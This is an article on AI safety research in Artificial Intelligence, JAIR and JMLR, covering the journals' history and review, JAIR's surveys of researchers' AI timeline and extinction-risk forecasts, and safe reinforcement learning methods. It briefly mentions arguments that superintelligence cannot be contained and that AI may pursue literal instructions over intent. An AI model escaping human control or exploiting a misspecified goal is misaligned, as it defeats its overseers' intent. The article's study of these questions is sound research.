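# AI Safety Research in Three Established Journals: Artificial Intelligence, JAIR and JMLR

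## The three journals and what counts as safety work

*Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ), the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) are peer-reviewed journals of AI research that first appeared in 1970, 1993 and 2000 respectively. Most of what they print has nothing to do with safety, but they have published surveys in which AI researchers forecast human-level machines, methods for robots to learn without damaging themselves, an argument that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, and mathematical work on what makes a system an agent.

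Safety work is research that aims to prevent harm from AI systems. One branch, AI alignment, tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. Alignment researchers mostly post preprints (papers made public before or without peer review) and submit to conferences. Comparatively few of their papers appear in journals, though the number depends on which papers one counts.

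### Founding, ownership and cost

The first issue of AIJ, in spring 1970, had three articles, according to dblp's bibliographic listing *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 1*. The first was Zohar Manna's article on the correctness of a class of computer programs. The journal grew with the field, from 300 pages in 1970 to almost 2,400 in 1991 (Bobrow, 1993, *Artificial intelligence in perspective*).

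Elsevier, a commercial publisher, publishes *Artificial Intelligence* (AIJ) monthly, but academics run the editorial side through a division of IJCAI, the body behind the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence. Elsevier also funds the editorial board, which has about $160,000 a year to spend on promoting AI research. Institutions pay for subscriptions, but under an agreement with IJCAI, any researcher who lacks access can get a free personal login.

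Steven Minton conceived JAIR in 1992 as an internet journal, and it published its first article in August 1993. Minton and Wellman (1999) recall that the editors had accepted two papers and rejected 18 by then. Minton and his colleagues ran the journal without a budget, using donated labour and computers. A nonprofit, the AI Access Foundation, publishes it today. JAIR is free to read, and its *FAQ* confirms that authors pay nothing to submit or publish.

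Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, founded JMLR in 2000 and modeled it on JAIR, which was also a nonprofit with free papers. The field's leading journal was then *Machine Learning*, owned by the publisher Kluwer. In October 2001, forty members of the *Machine Learning* editorial board resigned and endorsed JMLR. Jordan (2001) circulated their letter in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. They objected that an institution had to pay $1,050 a year for full access, that none of the money reached authors, and that the fee excluded researchers who could not afford it. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who later became three of the best-known academics warning about advanced AI.

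The editors who stayed replied in KDnuggets (2001) that *Machine Learning* articles were also free to read, on Kluwer's site for roughly the first six months and on authors' own pages at any time, and that a subscription mainly bought a bound copy. The Boston Globe reported that November that Kluwer had let authors post their papers only after the resignations, so the protest seems to have won a concession from the old journal as well. JMLR still charges neither authors nor readers. Its print edition lost money, and MIT Press gave it up at the end of 2004, when a small press called Microtome took it over.

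The three journals differ in scope. AIJ's *Call for Papers* invites work on AI in general, and AIJ's *About the Artificial Intelligence Journal* lists research notes, field reviews, position papers and book reviews alongside regular articles. JAIR also covers all of AI, in research articles, short technical notes and surveys. JMLR is narrower. According to JMLR's *Information for Authors*, the editors want theory and methods of machine learning, refuse applications to other fields, and consider surveys only by invitation. None of the three journals lists safety or alignment as a subject. The closest subject is "ethical AI", which AIJ lists. A safety paper therefore has to qualify as work on another subject, such as learning algorithms or multi-agent systems.

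### From submission to publication

*A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) shows how a paper moves through a journal. It surveys ways to keep a learning machine from doing damage, and was written by two researchers at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. According to its first page, JMLR received the paper in December 2013, received the revision in November 2014 and published it in August 2015, with Joelle Pineau as editor.

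At JMLR, an editor-in-chief now scans each new paper and can reject it without a written review if it is weak, out of scope or beyond the expertise of the available editors. Otherwise the paper goes to an action editor, a researcher who knows the area and decides whether to accept it. Pineau was the action editor for the safe reinforcement learning survey. The action editor can still reject the paper with one short review. If not, three reviewers write detailed technical reports before the action editor decides. Accepted papers may need small changes, which the action editor usually checks alone, and some rejected papers may be revised and resubmitted.

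JAIR works in much the same way, with an associate editor in the action editor's place. When a paper needs major revisions, the editor rejects it and encourages the authors to resubmit. The revised version nearly always returns to the same editor and reviewers, so that the authors do not face a new set of demands. In the 2025 figures in JAIR's *Transparent Publishing*, a new paper that passed the initial screening had about a 21% chance of acceptance at the first decision, and a paper resubmitted after encouragement had about a 67% chance. Counting one possible revision, 10.6% of all submissions are accepted, compared with 56.3% of those that pass screening, which implies that editors reject about four in five papers at screening.

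AIJ's editors usually obtain three reviews. According to AIJ's *About the Reviewing Process*, they ask reviewers to submit each one within six to eight weeks, but finding willing reviewers adds to the wait.

Conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, where most machine learning research appears, review papers on a fixed schedule. Everyone submits by the same deadline, reviewers read the papers over the same few weeks, authors get a short chance to reply, and the conference accepts or rejects each paper on a date set in advance. This seldom leaves time for a reviewer to ask for a new proof or experiment and then check it. Authors can send a rejected paper to the next conference, where different people will review it. In 2013, when JMLR's editors offered top conferences a track that would feed papers directly into the journal, one of their conditions was enough time for a round of revisions. JAIR's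 editors tend to immediately reject papers that a conference has turned down, unless the authors have greatly improved them.

### JAIR's special tracks

Several of JAIR's best-known papers on the future of AI came in through two special tracks, each with its own editors and criteria.

The AI and Society track covers AI's short- and long-term effects on society, and JAIR invites philosophers, economists, lawyers and historians to write for it as well as computer scientists. A paper may use existing techniques if their application is new. The track accepts ordinary articles, viewpoints of up to 2,000 words, pairs of opposing viewpoints, and discussions among several authors, all peer-reviewed. Russell once handled its papers on long-term societal impact, and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, handled AI and philosophy. These two appointments strongly suggest that the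 journal had an interest in very advanced AI.

JAIR's survey track is for articles that pull together a body of existing research, explain it to outsiders and point out its gaps. Its editors hold surveys to the same standard as research papers. JAIR has announced that it will pause survey submissions from December 1, 2026, to allow for new criteria, and plans to reopen them in January 2027.

Neither track has an obvious place for a questionnaire, but JAIR's editors were willing to stretch their categories for its two best-known ones, both about where AI is heading. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) polled machine learning researchers about the future of their field. JAIR published the results in AI and Society as a "viewpoint", a format meant for argued opinion. The much larger successor, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace,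 Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the survey track, perhaps because a questionnaire is also called a survey, although the track's guidelines describe literature reviews.

### Four technical ideas

Much of the rest of the journals' safety work is mathematical, and a few concepts recur in it.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program, the agent, acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can over time. An agent learning to hover a model helicopter, for example, might get a small reward for each moment of steady flight and a large negative one for a crash. It has to learn how to move the controls from these rewards, without being told.

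It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. "If the nose dips, pull back" is a small part of one. A policy can also involve chance. For example, the rule might be to pull back nine times out of ten when the nose dips.

The standard model of the whole situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts, which García and Fernández write as S, A, T and R: the states the world can be in (the helicopter's position, tilt and speed), the actions available, the transitions that determine which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state, and the rewards. In general the transitions are probabilities, since a gust of wind can send the same helicopter two different ways. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the earlier history adds nothing. The agent tries to maximise the expected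 value of its return, the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Two things can go wrong here even if the rewards are sensible. An average can look excellent while hiding a rare disaster, and an agent that learns by trying things will try some terrible ones.

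A causal model is a set of variables joined by cause-and-effect relations. It is used to predict the effect of an intervention, a change made to one of the variables from outside. For example, switching a heater on by hand warms the room. Someone who only watches the heater run on a thermostat will notice that it tends to be on when the room is cold, and might conclude that heaters make rooms cold. The correlation alone can't settle which variable influences which, but a causal model represents both directions, with an arrow from heater to temperature and another, through the thermostat, from temperature back to heater.

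### Two senses of safety work

García and Fernández wrote their survey with machines like the helicopter in mind. It covers costly robots, crashes, and policies that perform well on average but occasionally perform badly. In an earlier JAIR paper, *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, they tested an algorithm on car parking, pole balancing, helicopter hovering and running a simulated business. Engineers would have wanted this work even if nobody had ever worried about superintelligence.

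The 2025 survey by Grace and colleagues is a different kind of work. They asked researchers how likely advanced AI is to lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They would have had little reason to ask this without a concern about very advanced AI.

"Safety work" has a narrow sense, research motivated by risks from very advanced AI, and a wide sense, which adds research on avoiding harm that people would have done anyway. The Madrid survey counts only in the wide sense, while the extinction question counts in both. The choice of sense can greatly change how much safety work a journal appears to have published. JAIR lists 22 papers in its AI and Society track. Judging by their titles, two are clearly about machines that outdo people, the 2018 forecasting survey and the paper on containing superintelligence, and a model of a race to develop AI is arguably a third. Including the papers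 on bias, privacy, accidents and legal liability brings the total to about eleven, or half the track.

The narrow sense is hard to apply because motives are not always visible in a paper. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, JMLR, 2022) proves that a program which learns by copying a demonstrator can keep unlikely events unlikely. It adds that if any such event counts as "dangerous", the imitator would be relatively "safe" (quotation marks in the original). The main text never mentions risk from advanced AI. The clues to its motive are Cohen's affiliation with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for the study of threats to humanity's survival, and funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. A search of JMLR for existential risk would find the paper only through its acknowledgements. Other authors with the same worries quite possibly left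 no trace of them, since JMLR's reviewers judge the theorem and knowing the motive does not help them do so.

The wide sense is easier to apply, but it has no clear limit. If fairness in search results counts as safety work, then arguably so does much of robotics, and even Manna's article on correct programs in AIJ's first issue could be included. The narrow sense, with an allowance for papers like Cohen's, is the right one for judging whether alignment researchers use these journals. It is a poor guide to whether the journals contain results those researchers could use, because a theorem about avoiding crashes holds regardless of why it was proved.

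## Surveys of AI researchers' forecasts in JAIR

Three JAIR papers report what AI researchers think about the future of their field. Two are the forecasting surveys of 2018 and 2025 by Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues. The third, published in 2021 by Baobao Zhang, Markus Anderljung and their colleagues, covers whom researchers trust with AI and how much they care about its safety. In the best-known result, researchers surveyed in 2023, taken together, gave even odds that machines would be able to do every human task by 2047, though other answers from the same people point to 2116.

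### The 2016 survey

In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. They contacted 1,634 people, and 352 (21%) responded.

The survey's results could be biased if people with strong views were more likely to respond. To reduce this risk, the invitation left out the subject, and the questionnaire took only 12 minutes. Grace and colleagues also compared the public records of respondents with those of 399 people who had not responded. The respondents had fewer citations on average (about 2,700 against 4,500) and had spent less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Grace and colleagues describe these differences as small, which seems an understatement. But neither citations nor seniority predicted when a respondent expected human-level machines, so the differences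 probably had little effect on the forecast dates. Differences of opinion that don't appear in public records could still have affected the results.

Most respondents were asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group was asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility rather than adoption.

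Respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061. They gave FAOL a 50% chance within 122 years. Respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with North American degrees.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, from which Grace and colleagues built a probability curve. Half the respondents received fixed probabilities and estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half received fixed years and estimated the probability for each. In 2023, the fixed years for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

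Take a respondent in 2023 who receives the fixed probabilities and answers 5 years, 20 years and 50 years. These happen to be the median answers, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 data that AI Impacts published on its website. The next step is to fit a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times, since it starts at zero and can have a long tail to the right. Two numbers fix its form, a shape k and a scale θ, and the probability that the event has happened by year t is

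F(t) = (1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ)) × ∫₀ᵗ sᵏ⁻¹ e^(−s/θ) ds

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. The computer looks for the k and θ that make the squared errors as small as possible:

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

For this respondent, the best values are roughly k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years. The fitted curve gives 9.4% at 5 years, 50.3% at 20 and 89.5% at 50, which is very close to the three answers but matches none of them exactly. It also gives probabilities that the respondent did not, such as 24% within 10 years and 82% within 40.

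The last step is to average everyone's curves, one year at a time. If our respondent's curve gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2043, and two colleagues' curves give it 4% and 75%, the average for that year is 43%. Repeating this for every year produces the group's curve, and the headline date is the year when that curve reaches 50%.

A good reason to average probabilities rather than years is that some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues entered in 2023 as 100 million years. The mean of the years respondents gave for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000, although the median was 70. In an average of probabilities, a "never" answer simply contributes zero to the total for each year.

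Adamczewski objects to the gamma distribution because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance at 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that match every answer exactly, though, the group's curve hardly changed. The choice of average matters more. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean puts less probability on very early and very late dates, which makes the group look more confident. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

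### Trust and safety, 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI researchers about institutions and norms. In September and October 2019 they emailed 3,030 researchers who had published at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences or taken part in the 2016 survey, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had lower h-indexes, a measure of how much researchers publish and how often their work is cited. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign of a worrying bias in who responded.

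Respondents rated how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public's interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations scored highest, above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among companies, respondents had relatively high trust in OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft, and little in Facebook and the Chinese firms. These ratings are probably the survey's most outdated results, since OpenAI had announced only that March that it would stop being a pure nonprofit.

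Researchers and the American public disagreed most about the US military and the UN. Researchers working in the US gave the US military a trust score of 0.73, while the public gave it 1.56 in a similar survey a year earlier. The public gave the UN only 1.06. Researchers said they were willing to act on their distrust of the military. About 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation took up such work.

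In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 68% of respondents wanted the field to give safety research more priority. The figure in 2016 was about 48%, but Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition. In 2016, safety research meant work aimed mainly at minimising AI's risks, with long-term existential risk among the examples. In 2019, it meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend, goals few engineers would oppose. But the new wording can't fully explain the rise, because Grace and colleagues returned to the old definition in their later surveys and got 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023.

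Researchers supported safety in general more strongly than alignment in particular. Zhang and colleagues had respondents rate the importance of 13 problems that governments and companies might have to manage. The top five included the safety of self-driving cars, failures of critical AI systems, bias in criminal justice, privacy and mass surveillance. Researchers rated value alignment as significantly less important than the public did. Grace and colleagues presented respondents with Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

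The 2019 respondents also supported some limits on openness. A majority (59%) agreed that institutions should review research for possible harm before publishing it. Only 22% thought that researchers must always share a trained model, while 84% thought that they must always share a general description of the methods.

### The 2022 and 2023 surveys

Grace's 2025 paper covers two more rounds of the forecasting survey. In summer 2022, Grace and colleagues wrote to a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 738 (17%) took part. In October 2023 they widened the list to six venues, including JMLR, and found 20,066 email addresses. Of these, 1,607 bounced, and 2,778 (15%) of the remaining people answered. The 2023 survey was the largest of AI researchers up to then. JAIR published the paper two years later, in October 2025.

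This time respondents received $50. Grace and colleagues had first tested the payment on a small part of the list and found that it substantially raised the response rate. They again compared respondents with non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee.

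The survey's subject may have attracted people who were already worried about AI. As evidence against this, the paper reports that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. That is a demanding threshold, and 1,113 people had thought about them either "a lot" or "a great deal". In one appendix table, 71% of this group gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, which implies a median above 10%. In another, the median for those who had thought more is 5%. The tables can't both be right if they describe the same people, so it is hard to tell how much prior interest affected the results.

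The forecasts from the three rounds were as follows.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

(The paper's text has 2136 for FAOL in 2016, but its appendix has 2138, which agrees with the 122 years in the original paper.)

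The forecast date for HLMI barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year. ChatGPT was released between the last two survey rounds. The shift looks like a real change of opinion. The wider list of venues does not explain it, since respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost the same HLMI dates as the rest. The shift is also highly significant among people who answered the same version of the question in both years.

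All respondents in 2023 were also asked to suppose that HLMI will exist some day and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. Most (68%) considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. The share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The median was only 2% among the 2019 respondents, whose forecasts Zhang and others published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

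Each respondent was then asked one of three more direct questions about the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The share who put the chance at 10% or more was 47% when the cause was future AI advances, 51% when it was human inability to control advanced AI, and 41% when the question was limited to the next 100 years. The 51% is the upper end of the paper's reported range of 38% to 51%.

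The order of the first two figures is odd, because losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end humanity and so can't be the more probable of the two. Different people answered each question, so a gap this small could be chance. People also tend to find a specific story more likely than the general category it belongs to, which could also explain the gap. In either case, the percentages are only rough estimates.

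### When the wording moves the date by decades

In all three rounds, respondents predicted that FAOL would arrive more than sixty years after HLMI. Yet jobs are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and FAOL should arrive by the time HLMI does or very soon after.

In their 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues list possible explanations without choosing one. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may have read "occupation" as including physical work and "task" as not including it. Some may have answered about when employers would adopt the machines, in spite of the instructions. And before they reached FAOL, respondents had to date the automation of four particular jobs and then name an occupation that would be among the last to go, which might have put them in mind of obstacles.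 (Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common suggestion, so perhaps researchers find it hard to imagine a machine doing their own.)

In the 2025 paper, respondents as a group also predicted later dates for automating two of the four jobs, surgeon and AI researcher, than for HLMI. That means the group expected machines to do everything before they could do surgery. People seem to become more cautious as soon as they think about an occupation, even if they aren't asked about all occupations.

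The second effect comes from whether the survey fixes the probabilities and asks for years, or fixes the years and asks for probabilities. The two questions are logically equivalent, but in 2023 respondents who supplied years put even odds on HLMI by 2040, 17 years away, while those who supplied probabilities put even odds on it by 2057, 34 years away. Adamczewski's table of the raw answers shows a similar gap. The median respondent in the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, and the median respondent in the second group gave a 30% chance. The published forecast of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

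Averaging also hides disagreement between people. Adamczewski found that respondents form two large clusters on FAOL, one putting its probability by 2100 near zero and the other near certainty. The date of 2116 depends mostly on how many people are in each cluster, and few of them would recognise it as their own view.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the first two rounds, Scott Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 American poll, which found more support for letting "gays" serve in the military than for letting "homosexuals" serve. A computer vision researcher may never have considered when machines will do everything, and so has to make up an answer on the spot, which small cues in the wording can strongly influence.

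Grace and colleagues largely concede this. They write that when unimportant changes in wording produce large changes in the answers, even the aggregate is not an accurate guide. They argue that AI researchers are still among the best-placed people to guess, and that averages of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate. The second argument is weaker than it looks, because averaging cancels errors that scatter in different directions but not errors shared by everyone who reads the same question, such as these framing effects.

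Changes in the forecasts between survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because the wording of the questions stayed the same and its effect should roughly cancel out. The move from 2060 to 2047 is good evidence that researchers came to expect HLMI sooner, but much weaker evidence about when it will arrive. Anyone who cites the HLMI date should also give the FAOL date, but few do. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and 13 gave neither.

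Adamczewski proposes pooling the two sets of answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A single estimate stops people from picking the date they like. But if the two questions mean the same thing, at least one set of answers is badly off, and there is no particular reason to think the truth lies halfway between them.

### Objections to the extinction questions

The extinction figures drew more criticism than the dates. Several researchers criticized the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven,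 of the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

Dietterich is right that the question all respondents received assumes HLMI, but the three direct questions do not, and they produced more answers of 10% or above. He also doubts that most respondents analysed the risk carefully, which is harder to answer because they were not asked to justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others that supports this kind of doubt. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked, and were far lower when it included example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but no one has run that test on them.

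Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the list left out the main conferences on AI ethics and that busy senior people tend to ignore such invitations. The response rate among highly cited researchers was indeed low, but this seems to matter little. Among those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, almost the same as the 58% of all respondents. The share was somewhat lower, at 48%, among people with twenty years or more in their field.

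Another concern is that the funders of AI Impacts include Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into work on existential risk from AI. Grace answered that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. She also said that at least one survey should find out whether researchers take the risk seriously.

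Survey results also depend on the question asked. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry, behind malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). This is consistent with Grace's results, because a person can think that extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. Indeed, 86% of Grace's 2023 respondents called misinformation a substantial or extreme concern. The comparison suggests that the probability people assign to a risk is a poor measure of how much they worry about it.

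### The milestones so far

It is too early to score the HLMI forecast, but Grace and colleagues also asked when AI would be able to do narrower tasks, and many of the forecast dates have passed. They counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if the laboratory chose to.

The early results for the 2016 survey's forecasts were good. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) judged that AI had reached 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023, close to the 9 or so that the respondents' answers implied. Their Brier score was 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the milestone was reached, 0 if not), so lower is better. The respondents did only modestly better than someone who always says 50%, who would score 0.25. But when Levermore shuffled their forecasts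 among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the respondents had some idea of which milestones AI would reach first.

Alexander graded the 2016 and 2022 rounds separately, using the answers of people who were asked to give years. The table compares these answers with the 2016 dates that Grace and colleagues published, which combine answers to both versions of the question.

| Task | 2016, both versions | 2016, years only | 2022, years only | Reached |
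|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python code | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2050 | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2021–22 | 2027 | not by 2023 |

The school essay forecast impressed Alexander most because the 2016 respondents seem to have named the exact year, but they did so in only one version of the question. Combining both versions gives 2026, which is three years late. The grading is also debatable. Levermore did not count the essay as done in February 2023, and a history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay 5 out of 9, though he thought GPT-4, released soon afterwards, met the standard.

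The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than they expected and none came later. Some had already been reached before the survey. For example, an AI called Pluribus beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey closed, and the respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

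Alexander thinks people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, say five or ten, and give the same number whenever someone asks. The typical forecast date did shift later by three years between 2016 and 2022. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were partly lucky that progress matched a timeline that sounded reasonable at the time.

The forecasts have failed most clearly in mathematics. The Putnam is a mathematics contest for undergraduates, hard enough that the median score is often close to zero. In 2016 the surveyed researchers gave AI even odds of matching the contest's best entrants by about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. The 2022 respondents had already set the date 24 years earlier than the 2016 forecast, and were only about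 two years late.

In 2023 Grace and colleagues added a harder task, in which AI must solve a problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Respondents gave AI an even chance of doing this by 2050, the latest date for any of the 39 tasks. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years sooner.

A related milestone requires AI, working on its own, to routinely think up and prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals. The forecast date was 2059 in the 2016 survey and 2045 in the 2023 survey. A high Putnam score does not meet this milestone, because the contest's problems already have known solutions.

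Where forecasts about language, code and mathematics have proved wrong since 2022, they have mostly been too late. HLMI may still not come early, because it requires machines to do *every* task. Its date therefore depends on the slowest task, and progress on physical work has been slow. The 2016 respondents expected laundry-folding robots by about 2022, which was too early. In 2023, respondents gave even odds that robots could wire a new house by 2040. The record is a reason to think that 2047 is too late for most intellectual work, but it doesn't settle the date for other work.

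### Forecasts since 2023

Newer forecasts mostly give earlier dates, although they seldom concern quite the same event. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that in January 2022, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users on past accuracy, expected the first general AI system in 2055. By June 2025, they expected it in 2033, which is 14 years earlier than Grace's HLMI date. Part of the gap comes from the definition, since a system can meet the Metaculus criteria by passing a fixed set of tests, without beating people at everything.

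The main new expert survey is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its members include economists and technologists as well as computer scientists. They answer new questions every month, so it should be possible to check their accuracy much sooner than with a survey run every few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

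## Safe reinforcement learning in JMLR

Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to train an agent without it causing serious damage, either during training or after deployment. JMLR published a survey of the field in 2015 and a method for limiting rare disasters in 2018. Since 2023, researchers have used much the same mathematics to train chatbots.

### Two ways to make an agent safer

García and Fernández sort the methods into two families. One changes what the agent tries to maximise. The other keeps the same goal but changes how the agent explores, meaning how it tries out actions to learn what they do.

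The survey uses an example from Heger (1994) to show the danger of maximising the expected return. Leaving aside a small amount that both policies earn, one earns 311 on average but can earn as little as 44, while the other always earns 310. An agent that maximises only the average picks the first, risking a return 266 lower to gain 1 on average.

Under a worst-case criterion, the agent picks the policy whose worst outcome is best. Heger's algorithm does this by keeping the lowest value it has come across for each action a in each state s:

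Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The estimate can fall but never rise, so a single rare gust can make the agent avoid an action permanently. When Gaskett (2003) tried the algorithm in a simulated world with a cliff, its extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

Risk-sensitive criteria are milder. The agent maximises E(R) − βω, where R is the return, ω is some measure of risk and β sets how much the risk counts. Variance is a traditional choice for ω, but it penalises unusually high returns as much as unusually low ones. It can also fail to reflect danger, as in a small grid world that the survey describes, where a policy that heads straight for the dangerous squares has no more variance than one that heads straight for the goal. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005) instead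 set ω to the probability of ending in a state that the designers have marked as an error, such as a crash. The agent learns this probability from experience, so it has to reach error states repeatedly first.

Under a constrained criterion, the agent maximises its return using only policies that meet some condition. Moldovan and Abbeel require the agent to be able to get back to where it started with at least a chosen probability. A helicopter can't take off again after a crash, so the condition excludes policies that are likely to cause one, even if nobody has listed crashes as bad. But the agent needs a model of its surroundings to work out which moves it can reverse.

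Most methods that change the goal are meant to produce a safe policy by the end of training, but they allow accidents along the way. Changing how the agent explores can prevent those accidents. García and Fernández argue that an agent can't avoid them all without outside knowledge, because an agent that explores at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

The simplest outside help is to give the learner some knowledge before training begins. Martín H. and Lope won the helicopter event of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition with an evolutionary algorithm, which breeds and mutates a population of policies. They put copies of error-free teachers into the first generation and allowed only slight changes to them.

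Designers can also derive the whole policy from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2005) recorded a teacher flying a helicopter, used the recordings to learn a model of how the helicopter responds, and found a good policy in that model before testing it on the real machine. The resulting policy can outperform the teacher, but the recordings don't cover situations the teacher never met. A later JMLR paper on imitation addresses this gap.

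A teacher who stays available can help when the agent reaches unfamiliar states. In the algorithm that García and Fernández introduced in their JAIR paper, the agent stores states it has been in safely. If the current state is more than a distance θ from every stored state, the teacher chooses the action. They later decided that asking for help only beyond this boundary might be too late, so in a 2013 version the chance of asking grows gradually as the agent approaches it.

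An agent without a teacher can still use a measure of risk to guide its exploration. In Gehring and Precup (2013), the agent tracks the size of its prediction errors for each action in each state. Large errors suggest that it has little control there, so it gets a bonus for choosing actions whose results it can predict. But the agent also has to learn the risk measure, so it has little protection early in training.

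### Rewards, costs and a limit

Much of the later work starts from one version of the constrained criterion, the constrained Markov decision process. It adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a cost function, which puts a number on harm as the reward function puts a number on success, and a limit d. The problem is to

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where cₜ is the cost at step t.

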